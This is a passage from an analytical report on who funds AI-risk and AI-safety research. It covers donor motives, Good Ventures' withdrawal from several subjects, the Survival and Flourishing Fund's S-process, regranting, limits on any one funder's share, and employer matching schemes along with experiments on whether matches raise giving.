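His financial interests may explain some of this, since he invests in AI and would lose money if governments stopped its development. His early gifts also helped him as an investor, because he met the founders of DeepMind through Yudkowsky, though there is no sign that he planned this. He gave to the institute while also backing life extension and floating cities, so he may always have cared more about ambitious technology than about its dangers. If so, the change was more in his allies than in his views. His $1.6 million in gifts can't show whether he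 ever feared AI, because both enthusiasts and worriers could have supported the institute in its early years.

Thiel's dislike of regulation is common in his industry. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed more than 600 founders and leaders of technology companies. Most favoured redistribution and liberal social policies but were conservative about regulating business. Moskovitz and Tallinn therefore go against their peers' usual view, as well as their own financial interests, when they call for limits on AI. The survey covered politics in general and predates the AI boom, so it is weak evidence about donors to existential-risk work.

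### Bankman-Fried and reputation

Sam Bankman-Fried looks like the clearest case of a donor who gave to improve his image. He funded work on existential risk while defrauding FTX's customers. In messages to a journalist days after the exchange collapsed, he agreed that his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, though he added that it was not entirely one.

But a donor who wanted the public's admiration would more likely have chosen hospitals or disaster relief than AI risk in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, when many people still thought the subject was science fiction. AI risk was more likely to impress effective altruists, and Bankman-Fried hired people from that movement. He may also have believed in the cause and thought it justified fraud, and his conduct fits either explanation.

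Profit may also be a motive. FTX put $500 million into Anthropic, nearly 16 times what Bankman-Fried's charitable fund awarded to AI safety projects. Mathews and Goldman report that the stake sold for $884 million after FTX collapsed, and that the proceeds went towards repaying its customers. Bankman-Fried could have seen the investment as a way to make money, make AI safer, or both, much as Tallinn did.

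Closer attention to Sam Bankman-Fried's motives would probably not have protected the charities he funded. People who knew him well believed he was sincere, and they may have been partly right. Checking where the money came from would have been more useful, though FTX also deceived professional investors who had far more resources to investigate it.

### When motives matter

Tax relief can't explain most of the giving in these cases, and profit can't explain the transfer of the Anthropic shares. It is much harder to tell concern from a wish for influence, because people who fear a technology have good reason to want some control over it. A board seat at OpenAI would appeal both to a funder who wanted to prevent a disaster and to one who simply wanted to be important. Giving up influence when someone else seems better placed to use it would be one sign of concern. Tallinn's support for Muehlhauser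 is a small example, although Tallinn chose someone who shared his worries.

A donor's motive matters much less once a charity has received an unconditional gift. Vitalik Buterin has no role in the Future of Life Institute's decisions, so the institute can fund the same research even if he gave his tokens for fame or tax relief. The grant to OpenAI was different because it came with a board seat, which gave the funder a way to act on its motives.

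Most grants don't give the donor a board seat, but they run out after a year or two, so a recipient hoping for another has to think about what the donor will want next year. Even when a gift has no conditions, the donor chooses who receives it. A donor who wanted to protect an investment could fund honest researchers who already held convenient views, without asking them to change their work.

Motives matter most for money that donors have promised but not yet paid. A charity that hires staff on the strength of a pledge is relying on the donor to still want to give in five years. Musk and Thiel both lost interest in funding this work, and the founders of Anthropic can still change their minds about giving away the 80% of their wealth they have promised.

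## Whether a few donors set the research agenda

Donors can shape a research agenda without telling anyone what to find. They choose which groups exist, because a group without funding closes or never starts. They can reward some questions over others, which draws people already in the field towards topics that win grants. Grantees may also guess what a funder wants and change their plans without being asked.

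Each kind of influence would leave different evidence. If donors determine which groups exist, a group should shrink or close when its main donor leaves, and new work should appear after someone funds a new team. If grants draw researchers towards certain questions, topics should change after a funder's preferences change, and should change most among people who depend on its money. The hardest influence to detect is grantees guessing what a funder wants, because a project that nobody proposes leaves no rejected application. Evidence of it would have to come from private testimony, internal documents or an anonymous survey.

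### The turn away from theory

The biggest change in the field's agenda began in 2015 and 2016. According to Campos and Schiff, power moved at that time from the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to a group of effective altruists with closer links to AI companies. The institute saw safety as an extremely hard technical problem and thought AI might improve very suddenly. It worked on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an idealised decision-maker would behave. The newcomers thought the problem was easier and expected gradual progress, so they saw more value in experiments on existing systems.

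Holden Karnofsky, one of the newcomers' leaders, also built up Open Philanthropy's AI programme. Campos and Schiff think the programme's funding was extremely important. It let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" across the field.

Open Philanthropy's money probably sped up a change in the research agenda that progress in AI would have brought anyway. The timing fits the idea that money was the cause, but by 2020 it was also clear that large neural networks were the most likely route to powerful AI, and researchers could run experiments on them. Open Philanthropy also funded the older approach through its grants to the institute, which turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

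Campos and Schiff also suspect that the field's close ties to AI companies make its funders reluctant to support work that the companies would find too hostile. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at the grantmaker, offered some evidence against this in *lukeprog's quick takes*, where he listed examples of its staff and grantees criticising the leading companies. He called the list a convenience sample, and withdrew two names after a reader pointed out that the grantmaker had never funded their publication. The list shows that grantees can criticise AI companies in public, but not how often a funder turns down a project for being too hostile.

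### Good Ventures leaves several subjects

Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2023 and 2024 are a better test, because they show what happens when a dominant donor changes its mind. An early sign appears in Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)*, which describes grants of $2.96 million over two years to Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place. Of this, $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's work other than LessWrong and exploratory projects.

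In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Its grants total roughly $600 million a year, so these sub-causes received less than $30 million. Even a small share of its budget can be most of the money in a small field.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of what it was dropping, so outsiders had to piece one together. Animal welfare groups reported losing support for work on wild animals and invertebrates. Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, named four categories closer to existential risk:

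- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- questions that would remain even if AI did what people wanted, such as whether AI systems can have feelings and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- the "rationality community", including LessWrong, Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- outreach to high-school students

Todd, who had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also lists areas that Good Ventures was not funding, or not funding fully, for other reasons. They include nuclear security, most agent foundations work, and non-US think tanks that did not want to seem under American influence.

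Good Ventures explained that it had spread its leaders' time and energy too thin. Dustin Moskovitz gave more detail in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, a post that Alexander Berger wrote for other effective altruists. Moskovitz said the cuts were to areas that combined "low conviction" with a high potential for pain, and that attention, stress and political influence limited him more than money did. He felt responsible for whatever his grants led to. He also thought that the rationality community's habit of judging ideas separately from the people who hold them made room for fringe views. He no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if funding it did good on balance.

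Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, puts more weight on Moskovitz's reputation. He argues in the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* that a project had to be obviously free of reputational risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts admit that the episode is one-sided. Moskovitz called "PR risk" an unnecessarily narrow way to think about his decision.

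The decision affected what researchers could study, though neither man describes an attempt to dictate their conclusions. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and Good Ventures chose not to pay for it. This is good evidence that the donors' own views, not only their specialists' analysis, decide which subjects get money. Good Ventures did not reopen the subject until October 2025. It also agreed to consider, case by case, more right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future.

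The rule for the rationality community covered more than research topics. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes a statement from Lightcone that almost any involvement in building that community ruled a project out, even if the case for funding it rested on something else. A group could therefore lose money for safety research because it was also involved in building the community.

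### What happened to the grantees

Some affected groups found other donors. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, an online discussion from late 2024, the Shrimp Welfare Project reported that 80–90% of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. The Navigation Fund agreed to fill the gap until the end of 2026.

The research group Rethink Priorities also got money from the Navigation Fund for its work on insects, but had no secure funding for its other work on invertebrates and wild animals. It thought it had also lost significant funding for research on whether AI systems can have feelings, and had replaced only some of it, with no long-term commitments. Leaf, which works with high-school students, was short of money and knew of no donor who had stepped in. These groups chose to reply, so they may not be typical.

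Lightcone survived, but Habryka says he stopped substantial work on one of its projects, Lightspeed Grants, largely because Open Philanthropy ended its support for everything except LessWrong. Lightspeed Grants was meant to help new donors give money to the field. Moskovitz replied that the field had lost valuable time and that he accepted "a good deal of responsibility". Both men wanted the field to depend less on its main funder, but that funder's decision hurt an attempt to bring this about.

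Since losing its largest donor, Lightcone Infrastructure has turned to public fundraising. Its page *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised towards a $2 million goal. The organisation has continued to produce public work, and the page lists the websites for AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

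Todd guesses that groups in the excluded categories could reach only about 25% of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimates that in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round, their projects had to look 1.5 to 3 times as good per dollar as ones that Good Ventures would consider. These are one recommender's estimates, but they suggest that a dominant donor can make a subject much harder to work on without making it impossible.

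### Projects that nobody proposes

The evidence that grantees try to guess what funders want is mostly anecdotal. An adviser to wealthy donors, who runs a small fund himself, describes strategy meetings where staff ask what Coefficient Giving would think. It is normal to ask what a major funder thinks. His account does not show whether the organisations then dropped a plan they believed in, which is the important question.

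Moskovitz's own comments are stronger evidence because they count against him. When Habryka told him that people at Open Philanthropy had become more cautious, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had a "chilling effect", which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. But he did not work in the office with those people and was relying on Habryka's account of what they felt.

The argument over conservative groups shows how hard it is to settle whether a few donors set the research agenda. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy work. He said this should make little difference, because his team had searched for such projects for years and could find other donors for the good ones. According to him, millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but there were too few promising projects.

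Habryka answered that Good Ventures' limits discourage people from starting such projects. Founders who expect the largest donor to turn them down may do something else. The grantmaker then sees few applicants and concludes that money is not the problem. Since both accounts predict few applicants, a public promise of money for conservative groups, from a donor those groups trusted, would help to test which account is correct. If good applications then arrived, Habryka would probably be right.

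New technical ideas face a similar difficulty. Campos and Schiff point out that only a few dozen people work on some promising approaches, so a few rejected applications could leave one untested.

### Does money come before research interest?

A dataset compiled in 2026 allows a rough comparison of when grants and papers on a subject increased. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, and sorts them into 18 research directions. Its compiler linked each event to a source and separately counted papers on each subject in a large online archive. If donors lead the agenda, grants for a subject should rise before papers do.

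| Direction | What it involves | Recorded grants | Papers or research activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside an AI model | About $1 million in total | 69 papers in 2021, 657 in 2025 |
| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous abilities | About $97 million, nearly all in 2024–2025 | Specialist groups from 2022 |
| AI control | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | $32 million to Redwood Research in 2021–2023 | Papers rose after the grants |
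| Governance | Laws, policies and institutions for AI | $0.4 million in 2018, $18.4 million in 2023 | Fewer papers than the money would predict |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training models on people's judgements of their answers | None | 25 papers in 2021, 1,777 in 2025 |

Interpretability seems to have grown without donors. It has about 37 times the field's average number of papers per grant dollar. AI companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did much of the important work. Actual charitable funding for interpretability is probably well above $1 million, though, because the dataset contains only 79 grants and a general grant to an organisation may support interpretability without mentioning it.

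Donors funded the team that developed AI control before it had taken up the subject. Redwood Research started in 2021 and had set out its agenda for this new line of research by 2023, but the dataset counts the earlier grants as money for control. This is stronger evidence that funders influence which groups exist than that they choose the research questions.

The dataset has no grants for evaluations before 2024, but Open Philanthropy had already supported the Alignment Research Center, where the testing organisation METR began, so the apparent order is misleading. Nearly four-fifths of the later money came from government bodies in Canada, Australia, the US and the European Union, so private donors were not the main cause of the increase.

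Training AI on human feedback is the clearest example of how AI development itself can drive research. Companies adopted the method because it made their chatbots more useful, and it became standard in commercial models. Donations may have helped at the beginning, since they still funded OpenAI when Paul Christiano worked on the method there in 2017, but they cannot explain the rise to 1,777 papers a year.

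The field as a whole followed a similar pattern. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the number of distinct safety papers roughly doubled, from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023, while Open Philanthropy's recorded AI grants fell by more than a third. Some of the 2023 papers probably came from earlier grants, since research takes time, but the count kept rising, reaching 3,813 in 2025. Many people who did not need these donors' grants had become interested in the same questions.

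The dataset has serious limits. Its compiler searched recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones, so a rise in events may only reflect better records. Keyword searches pick up unrelated papers and miss both policy reports and the blogs where much of the theory appears, so the theorists and governance groups look less productive than they are. Government bodies account for about 44% of the recorded grant money, but some of those figures are planned budgets rather than payments. The data can be evidence against the claim that donors control everything, but they can't measure how much influence donors have.

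Donors seem to have the most influence over small nonprofits and unusual subjects, which have few other sources of money, and much less over subjects that companies and governments also want to fund. Even a well-informed funder can be slow to respond to changes. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to recognise that better AI had made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been making independent grants in the area in the meantime.

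### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process is the most elaborate system for letting people other than the donor influence grants. A panel of recommenders studies the applications. For each organisation, every recommender then estimates how valuable the first dollar would be, how quickly the value of further dollars would fall, and when more money would stop being useful. Together these estimates form a marginal utility function. The recommenders discuss their estimates and can change them.

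Each donor then draws up similar schedules for the recommenders, showing how much the donor values letting each one direct another dollar. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* explains that software uses all these numbers to simulate the results of delegating the donor's money in different ways. The donor can make final adjustments before deciding what to give.

A simplified example shows why this differs from a vote. Suppose a donor lets two recommenders, Ana and Ben, direct $400,000 each. They can give to three groups in blocks of $200,000. The numbers are the scores each recommender gives to a group's first and second block.

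| | Testing group | Policy group | Theory group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, then 6 | 7, then 4 | 0, then 0 |
| Ben | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 | 6, then 5 |
| Average | 7.5, then 5 | 5.5, then 3.5 | 3, then 2.5 |

Ana gives one block to the testing group and one to the policy group. Ben gives both of his to the theory group, which receives $400,000 even though Ana thinks it is worthless. If the donor had used the average scores instead, the testing and policy groups would have received $400,000 each and the theory group nothing.

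The fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says that the process deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like. This should help unusual ideas, which a committee looking for agreement would tend to reject, but one enthusiast could also back something harmful.

The donor keeps a great deal of power. If the donor in the example trusted Ana more and let her direct $600,000, Ben could give the theory group only $200,000. Donors can also make grants that the process did not recommend. Jaan Tallinn also supplies written priorities, so the recommenders choose within limits that he helps to set.

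The fund has tried to widen the range of views. In 2025 it added separate panels for projects that promote freedom and fairness, and each group's total was the sum of the panels' recommendations. It also added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", presumably an artificial panel member with the average of the others' scores, which would give broadly popular projects some extra help. Even so, most of that year's money went to work on AI. The panels may all have judged AI the most important subject, or the choice of recommenders and the donor's priorities may have made that result likely.

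The system has still provided an alternative to Good Ventures. In the round Todd describes, the fund had planned to give $5–15 million but gave over $19 million because it saw so many good projects that lacked money. By his account, it gave $2.7 million to the Center for AI Safety and its political arm, neither of which Open Philanthropy was then funding. The fund may become less independent of Good Ventures now that Moskovitz supplies almost half the money for its main round. But the process could also lead him to support groups that Good Ventures would not have chosen.

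### Regranting

Regranting is quicker than a panel and lets more people judge grants independently, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Volunteers called speculators make the Survival and Flourishing Fund's quick grants. According to *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, the fund later adjusts each speculator's budget through a system it calls "impact futures". Such a system can reward good judgement, but it may also encourage speculators to guess what the people who score their grants will like.

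Regranting is most useful at the start of a project. Todd notes that a large grantmaker can easily miss new organisations that need less than $250,000, or grants that must be made quickly. He suggests that smaller donors find such groups and pass the successful ones on to Open Philanthropy. This would let more ideas get initial funding, though the largest funder would still decide which could grow.

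Donors who let others choose their grants still get some of the blame for them. Moskovitz once proposed giving a regranting organisation a permanent endowment so that he would no longer be responsible for its decisions. His team told him that critics would blame him anyway. He agreed, and cited a 2019 grant to a group that later supported San Francisco's controversial district attorney, Chesa Boudin. People in the city still associated Moskovitz with Boudin, although he had not voted for him and the grant was for unrelated work. Donors who expect this will be tempted to choose regranters unlikely to embarrass them, which reduces the variety that regranting is meant to add.

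### Limits on one funder's share

Many grantees limit the share of their budget that any one funder can provide, and these limits can also be a remedy for dependence on a few donors. For example, a group that will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $1 million elsewhere can accept up to $1 million from Good Ventures. If another donor gives $100,000, the group can accept an additional $100,000 from Good Ventures.

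The size of this effect depends on the limit. With a limit of one-third, each outside dollar allows Good Ventures to give only 50 cents more. The effect disappears if the group is below its limit or if Good Ventures does not want to give more. The extra money is not new to the field, because Good Ventures would probably have given it to another group.

A limit protects a group from depending on one funder, but it can magnify the loss of other donations. If the group in the example loses $200,000 from its outside donors, it must also give up $200,000 from Good Ventures, and its budget falls from $2 million to $1.6 million. Meeting the limit in the first place can also require large cuts. Todd says groups often get 80% of their money from one donor. A group with a $1 million budget, $200,000 of it from other sources, would have to shrink to $400,000 to meet a limit of one-half, unless it found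 new donors. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered one-to-one matches to help grantees diversify their funding.

Groups also need to look at where their funders' money comes from, because separate funders can draw on the same donor. Suppose a group gets half its budget from Good Ventures and half from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. If Moskovitz supplied 46% of the fund's half, the same as his share of the 2026 round, about 73% of the group's budget comes from his fortune.

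FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, has diversified its funding more than most. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund as the main sources of commitments made in 2025. The group planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to start work on policy. It said the mix of funders would help it stay independent and survive changes in available funding.

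FAR.AI is safer with five funders than with one, but the five are less separate than they look. Open Philanthropy founded the Georgetown center with a $55 million grant, so some of the center's contribution may come from the same fortune as Coefficient Giving's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, backs the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI has not said how much each funder promised, so outsiders can't tell whether losing any one of them would force it to abandon its plans.

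## Cash matching by employers: how it works and whose gift it is

Donations from ordinary employees also let an organisation depend less on a few rich funders, and many technology companies promise to add to them. These cash schemes are older than Anthropic's matching of share gifts and much smaller per person. Microsoft's giving programme began in 1983, and the company's *Making a difference through giving* puts the total since then at $3.47 billion, including employees' own donations.

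### From the gift to the match

Suppose a Microsoft employee gives $10,000 to a charity that studies the dangers of AI. She can donate through the company's giving website, or pay the charity directly and then file a request for Microsoft to match her gift. Microsoft's *CY25 Max the Match*, a guide for charities, advises them to remind donors to file this request.

A contractor, Benevity, then checks the charity for Microsoft. Benevity keeps a database of more than 2 million nonprofits for the employers it serves. It confirms that the charity has valid legal status, screens it against sanctions lists and other watchlists, and applies its own terms of use, which forbid hate speech and military use of the money, among other things. If the charity also meets Microsoft's criteria, Microsoft adds $10,000 and the charity receives $20,000 in total.

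Microsoft pays at most $15,000 per employee in a calendar year, including $25 for each hour the employee volunteers. If it has already matched $10,000 of an employee's gifts and she volunteers for 100 hours, Microsoft pays the charity another $2,500, which leaves $2,500 of her limit for that year. If a colleague gives $100,000, Microsoft adds only $15,000, or 15 cents for each dollar.

Other large technology companies offer similar terms. Apple describes its scheme in an undated guide for employees, and NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, gives its cap in *Employee Volunteer Group in Santa Clara*. Google's current terms are harder to confirm, and the figure below comes from *In-Kind Donation Demo*, a listing by Double the Donation, which sells matching software.

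| Company | Match for each dollar given | Yearly cap per employee | Volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $1 | $15,000 | $25 an hour, within the cap |
| Apple | $1 | $10,000 | $25 an hour, within the cap |
| NVIDIA | $1 in older guidelines | $10,000 | Counts towards the cap |
| Google, according to Double the Donation | $1 | $10,000 | Separate terms not given |

Not every large company has such a scheme. Amazon has matched gifts only during limited-time campaigns, according to a list of employers that the veterans' charity Wounded Warriors compiled.

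Microsoft's programme is open to public charities and their foreign equivalents, but not to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups. An employee with $5,000 to give can therefore send $10,000 to a research charity, counting the match, or $5,000 to a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI laws. Religious groups did not qualify in 2011 either, though their secular programmes could (Espirito, 2011, *Connecting nonprofits to the Microsoft employee giving campaign*).

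The sums are large but spread thinly. Microsoft and its employees gave about $255 million in 2025 to 36,500 nonprofits and schools, an average of roughly $7,000 each. In one of Google's yearly giving weeks, the American Civil Liberties Union, a food bank, GiveDirectly and Doctors Without Borders topped the list of organisations, according to Google's *Wrapping up a year of impact with holiday giving*.

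### What reached catastrophic-risk organisations

The best public record of company money in this field comes from the Lifeboat Foundation, one of its oddest groups. Eric Klien, who ran an online dating business, founded it in Nevada in 2002 to protect humanity from dangers such as engineered viruses, self-replicating nanomachines and hostile AI. It was one of the seven groups that Open Philanthropy listed in 2014, but the writer Sonia Arrison, one of its advisers, described it as basically a website that raised money for various things. By late 2011 it had raised a little over $500,000 from individuals and corporate matching programmes, and had spent most of it on conferences and papers.

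On the page for its main membership scheme, *Lifeboat 500*, the Lifeboat Foundation asks supporters for $1,000 a year for 25 years and urges them to get their employers to match the fees. It also publishes a donor list that includes very small gifts. Among gifts of about $10 or more, it names seven large employers, two of them outside the technology industry.

| Employer | Amount | Date on the list |
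|---|---|---|
| McKesson, a drug distributor | $4,900 | October 2018 |
| Fannie Mae, a mortgage finance company | $3,020 | January 2010 |
| Hewlett-Packard | $1,081 | May 2008 |
| Sun Microsystems | $1,000 | March 2009 |
| Oracle | $600 | June 2011 |
| Microsoft | $200 | June 2017 |
| Meta | $10.45 | November 2024 |

Together they gave about $10,800. Jaan Tallinn alone gave $10,600. The four companies that joined the list before 2012 account for $5,701, or about 1% of the $500,000 Lifeboat had raised by then.

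Lifeboat does not identify which of these payments were matches, but most of them probably were. Sun had a matching scheme, because *Thank GNUs, 1999*, a donor list from the GNU Project, a free-software project, includes the "Sun Microsystems Matching Gift Program". Meta's $10.45 also seems too small to be a grant approved by its executives. The total for matches could be higher, since Lifeboat may have credited some of them to the employee. One entry from 2009 records $300 plus a $700 "matching donation" but not who matched it.

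Smaller companies are on the list for another reason. Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past* suggests that most recent donors are businesses that want a link from Lifeboat's website to improve their search rankings. The list supports this, as it is full of injury lawyers, roofers and casinos, and one law firm's $50 gift came with the message "Please add text link to donor page".

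Lifeboat may no longer qualify for matches. Protos found that the IRS has listed it since 2020 among the organisations that automatically lost their charitable status by filing no returns for three years in a row. The IRS leaves charities on the list after restoring their status, so Lifeboat may have regained its status, but it had not answered a request for proof when Protos published its article.

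The records are worse for the rest of the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute names its larger contributors, but there seems to be no public total of the employer matches that it or the other groups on the 2014 list have received. Their public tax returns would not help much, because they usually leave out donors' names. The accounts of Oxford and Cambridge probably don't list matches for the centres there separately. Contractors can also make matches harder to trace. In Britain, for example, Benevity pays charities through a separate foundation, so a charity's books might show that foundation's name instead of the employer's.

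If ten employees had each used all of Microsoft's current $15,000 matching cap, they would have brought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $150,000 in company money, or 14% of its 2014 budget. It would take about 21,600 such employees to equal the $324.3 million that Coefficient Giving's AI fund lists for 2025. Cash matching may have helped small groups in the early years, but it can't replace a large funder today.

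### Whose gift is it?

In the accounts, the match is the company's gift. The company pays it, and the employee can deduct only her own donation. But the company doesn't choose the charity. Kevin Espirito, who managed the programme at Microsoft, wrote in 2011 that employees "dictate" where their matching funds go. Charities often asked him how to get on Microsoft's list, and he told them there was no list.

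The $200 beside Microsoft's name on Lifeboat's list suggests that at least one person at Microsoft liked Lifeboat. It isn't evidence that the company's leaders agreed with Lifeboat or had even heard of it. It would be a mistake for a critic to use the list to argue that Microsoft pays for talk of extinction, or for a charity to present the $200 as an endorsement.

Charities can easily prevent this confusion. The GNU Project did so by adding the words "Matching Gift Program" to Sun's name. A school, ECFS, thanks both the companies and "the donors who requested the matching funds". Lifeboat prints only the company's name.

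Companies can also take credit for their employees' money. Microsoft states on its web page that "we contributed $255.6M" in 2025, a figure that combines the company's match with employees' own donations. NVIDIA reports the two amounts separately. According to its *FY26 Foundation Annual Report*, employees gave more than $34 million in the 2026 fiscal year and directed nearly $30 million of company money.

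A company's name on a gift is stronger evidence of its approval when the company draws up the list of recipients. Google once set up a $30 million holiday fund for more than 35 nonprofits and asked employees to help direct the money to "a core group of organizations". Employees had a say there too, but only charities that Google had already approved could receive the money.

Whether a matched gift is best credited to the employee or the company depends on why one is asking. It makes sense to credit the employee, who chose the charity, when asking who shapes the research agenda, and the company when asking who could take the money away.

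### What the company still controls

Employees can choose only among the charities their company's rules allow, and companies sometimes change those rules for reasons unrelated to tax status. Until late 2025, Microsoft reportedly had Benevity screen out groups on a "hate map" published by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation. The map includes some well-known conservative Christian charities as well as chapters of the Ku Klux Klan. O'Neil (2026), in *Microsoft Stops Discriminating Against Conservatives*, reports that Microsoft told a Christian investment firm it had dropped the filter, after the firm filed a shareholder proposal about it.

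The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported this account from the investment firm, and Microsoft did not comment. But it fits what Benevity says about its service. The filter was optional, so Microsoft chose to use it. Benevity also says that a charity may be ineligible for one employer's programme, in which case it disappears from the website only for that employer's staff.

An AI company could use the same feature to stop matching gifts to a group that criticised it, and outsiders might not notice. There is no sign that any company has done this to a catastrophic-risk organisation. Employees could still give their own money, so the group would lose only the match.

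If Benevity suspects that a charity has broken its terms, it pauses payments while the charity appeals. If the appeal fails, Benevity removes the charity and returns the money donated since the pause. A small group that had already budgeted for those gifts would have to find the money elsewhere.

Caps can also influence where employees give. Fuller (2010), then Google's director of charitable giving, announced that the company had raised its cap to $12,000 per employee. By 2012 Google had split this cap in two, according to 3BL Media, with $6,000 for any eligible nonprofit and $6,000 only for relief or development work. A Google employee who gave $12,000 to a group working on AI risk would have had half of it matched. If she had split the money equally between that group and a famine charity, Google would have matched all of it.

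Companies raise and lower these limits as they like. Google later announced a cap of $6,000, half the 2010 figure. Microsoft raised its cap from $12,000 to $15,000 (Meisner, *Microsoft Employee Giving Campaign enhanced to raise next billion for nonprofits*). One undated version of NVIDIA's *Matching Gifts Program* set the limit at $2,500 a year per employee and another set it at $1,000, compared with $10,000 now. Charities have no say in these changes and should not treat matches as reliable income.

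### Do matches make people give more?

The best-known test is a field experiment by the economists Dean Karlan and John List, *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). They worked with a politically liberal American nonprofit that sent fundraising letters to 50,083 previous donors. A third of them, chosen at random, got an ordinary letter. The rest got a letter that also offered a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar they gave. These letters also varied in the maximum size of the match and the example gift they suggested.

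Offering a match raised the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%. It raised the average amount given per letter, excluding the match, by 19%, from 81 cents to 97 cents. Donors did not give larger amounts, so the gain came from more people giving.

A more generous ratio made no clear difference. Letters offering a one-to-one match brought in about 94 cents each, as did letters offering three to one. Each matching dollar drew about 13 cents of extra donations at one to one and about 4 cents at three to one, because the matching donor paid three times as much for the same result. If the matching donor would have given the charity the money anyway, those extra cents are the match's only benefit.

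Even this modest effect was concentrated in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where the match increased donations per letter by 55%. It had little effect in other states. In a later experiment with nearly 20,000 past donors to a charity, Karlan, List and Eldar Shafir (2011) found only weak evidence that matches worked. Active supporters responded well, while people who had stopped giving either ignored the offer or gave less.

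Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul found a clearer problem in *Matched Fundraising* (2011). They had the Bavarian State Opera in Munich write to about 14,000 regular operagoers to raise money for a project. Some letters didn't mention a large donor, some mentioned that a donor had already given €60,000, and others mentioned that the donor would use the money to match other people's gifts. The differences between the letters affected how much people gave but had little effect on the share who gave.

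| What the letter offered | Average gift, without the match |
|---|---|
| No large donor | €74 |
| A large donor who had already given €60,000 | €132 |
| A match of 50 cents per euro | €101 |
| A match of one euro per euro | €92 |

Economists call this crowding out. People give less of their own money because the match will make up the difference. The opera would have done best to accept the €60,000 and announce it. Matching still did better than the letter that mentioned no large donor, but that may be only because people learned that someone rich admired the project.

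Stephan Meier (2007) had company matching schemes in mind when he ran an experiment at the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to give to two social funds. An anonymous donor matched the gifts of a randomly chosen group of students. More students in this group gave while the match lasted, but their willingness to give fell after it ended, which may have undone the gain. An employer that closes its scheme could leave its employees less generous than before.

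None of these experiments tested an employer's permanent scheme, and there are good reasons to expect different results. An opera lover may take a €60,000 gift as a sign that the project is good, whereas a match that covers almost any charity gives no such sign and so might encourage people less. But an employee sees the offer every year, and her colleagues may press her to use it. At Google, employees sign up to match one another's gifts during the giving week, which adds a social reason to take part.

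The companies' own figures don't show whether matching leads employees to give more. Donations by NVIDIA's employees rose by nearly 28% in the 2026 fiscal year and company matching by 34%, but the employees also had more to give because they own shares in one of the world's most successful companies. A better test would compare individual employees' donations before and after NVIDIA raised its cap. If people who had been giving $2,500 moved up towards $10,000 while similar employees at other companies did not, the match would probably be the reason.

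### When an employer's match is counterfactual

A match can bring a charity new money even if it does not make anyone more generous. If the employee who gives $10,000 would have given the same amount without a match, the charity gains the company's $10,000. If the match persuades her to give $12,000 instead, the charity gets $24,000, a gain of $14,000. But she might decide that the charity should get $10,000 in total, give $5,000 and let Microsoft pay the rest. The charity then gains nothing, and she saves $5,000.

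When an employer matches a gift to a catastrophic-risk organisation, the company's contribution is usually easier to judge than that of a challenge-match donor, who might have given the money anyway. Microsoft would almost certainly not have sent Lifeboat $200 on its own initiative, so the match was extra money for Lifeboat unless the employee would otherwise have given that amount herself.

The cap complicates this. An employee who already gives $15,000 a year to a food bank has used up her Microsoft match. If she gives another $5,000 to a group working on AI risk, that gift isn't matched. If she instead moves $5,000 from the food bank to the group, the group receives $10,000 including the match, and the food bank loses the same amount. The match then gives the AI group money it wouldn't otherwise have received, but adds nothing to charity as a whole.

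A company that sets aside a fixed amount for charity each year may pay for a larger match by making fewer grants of its own. Employees then gain some control over where the money goes, but charities as a group are no better off. Companies rarely explain how they set these budgets, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a match increases a company's total giving.

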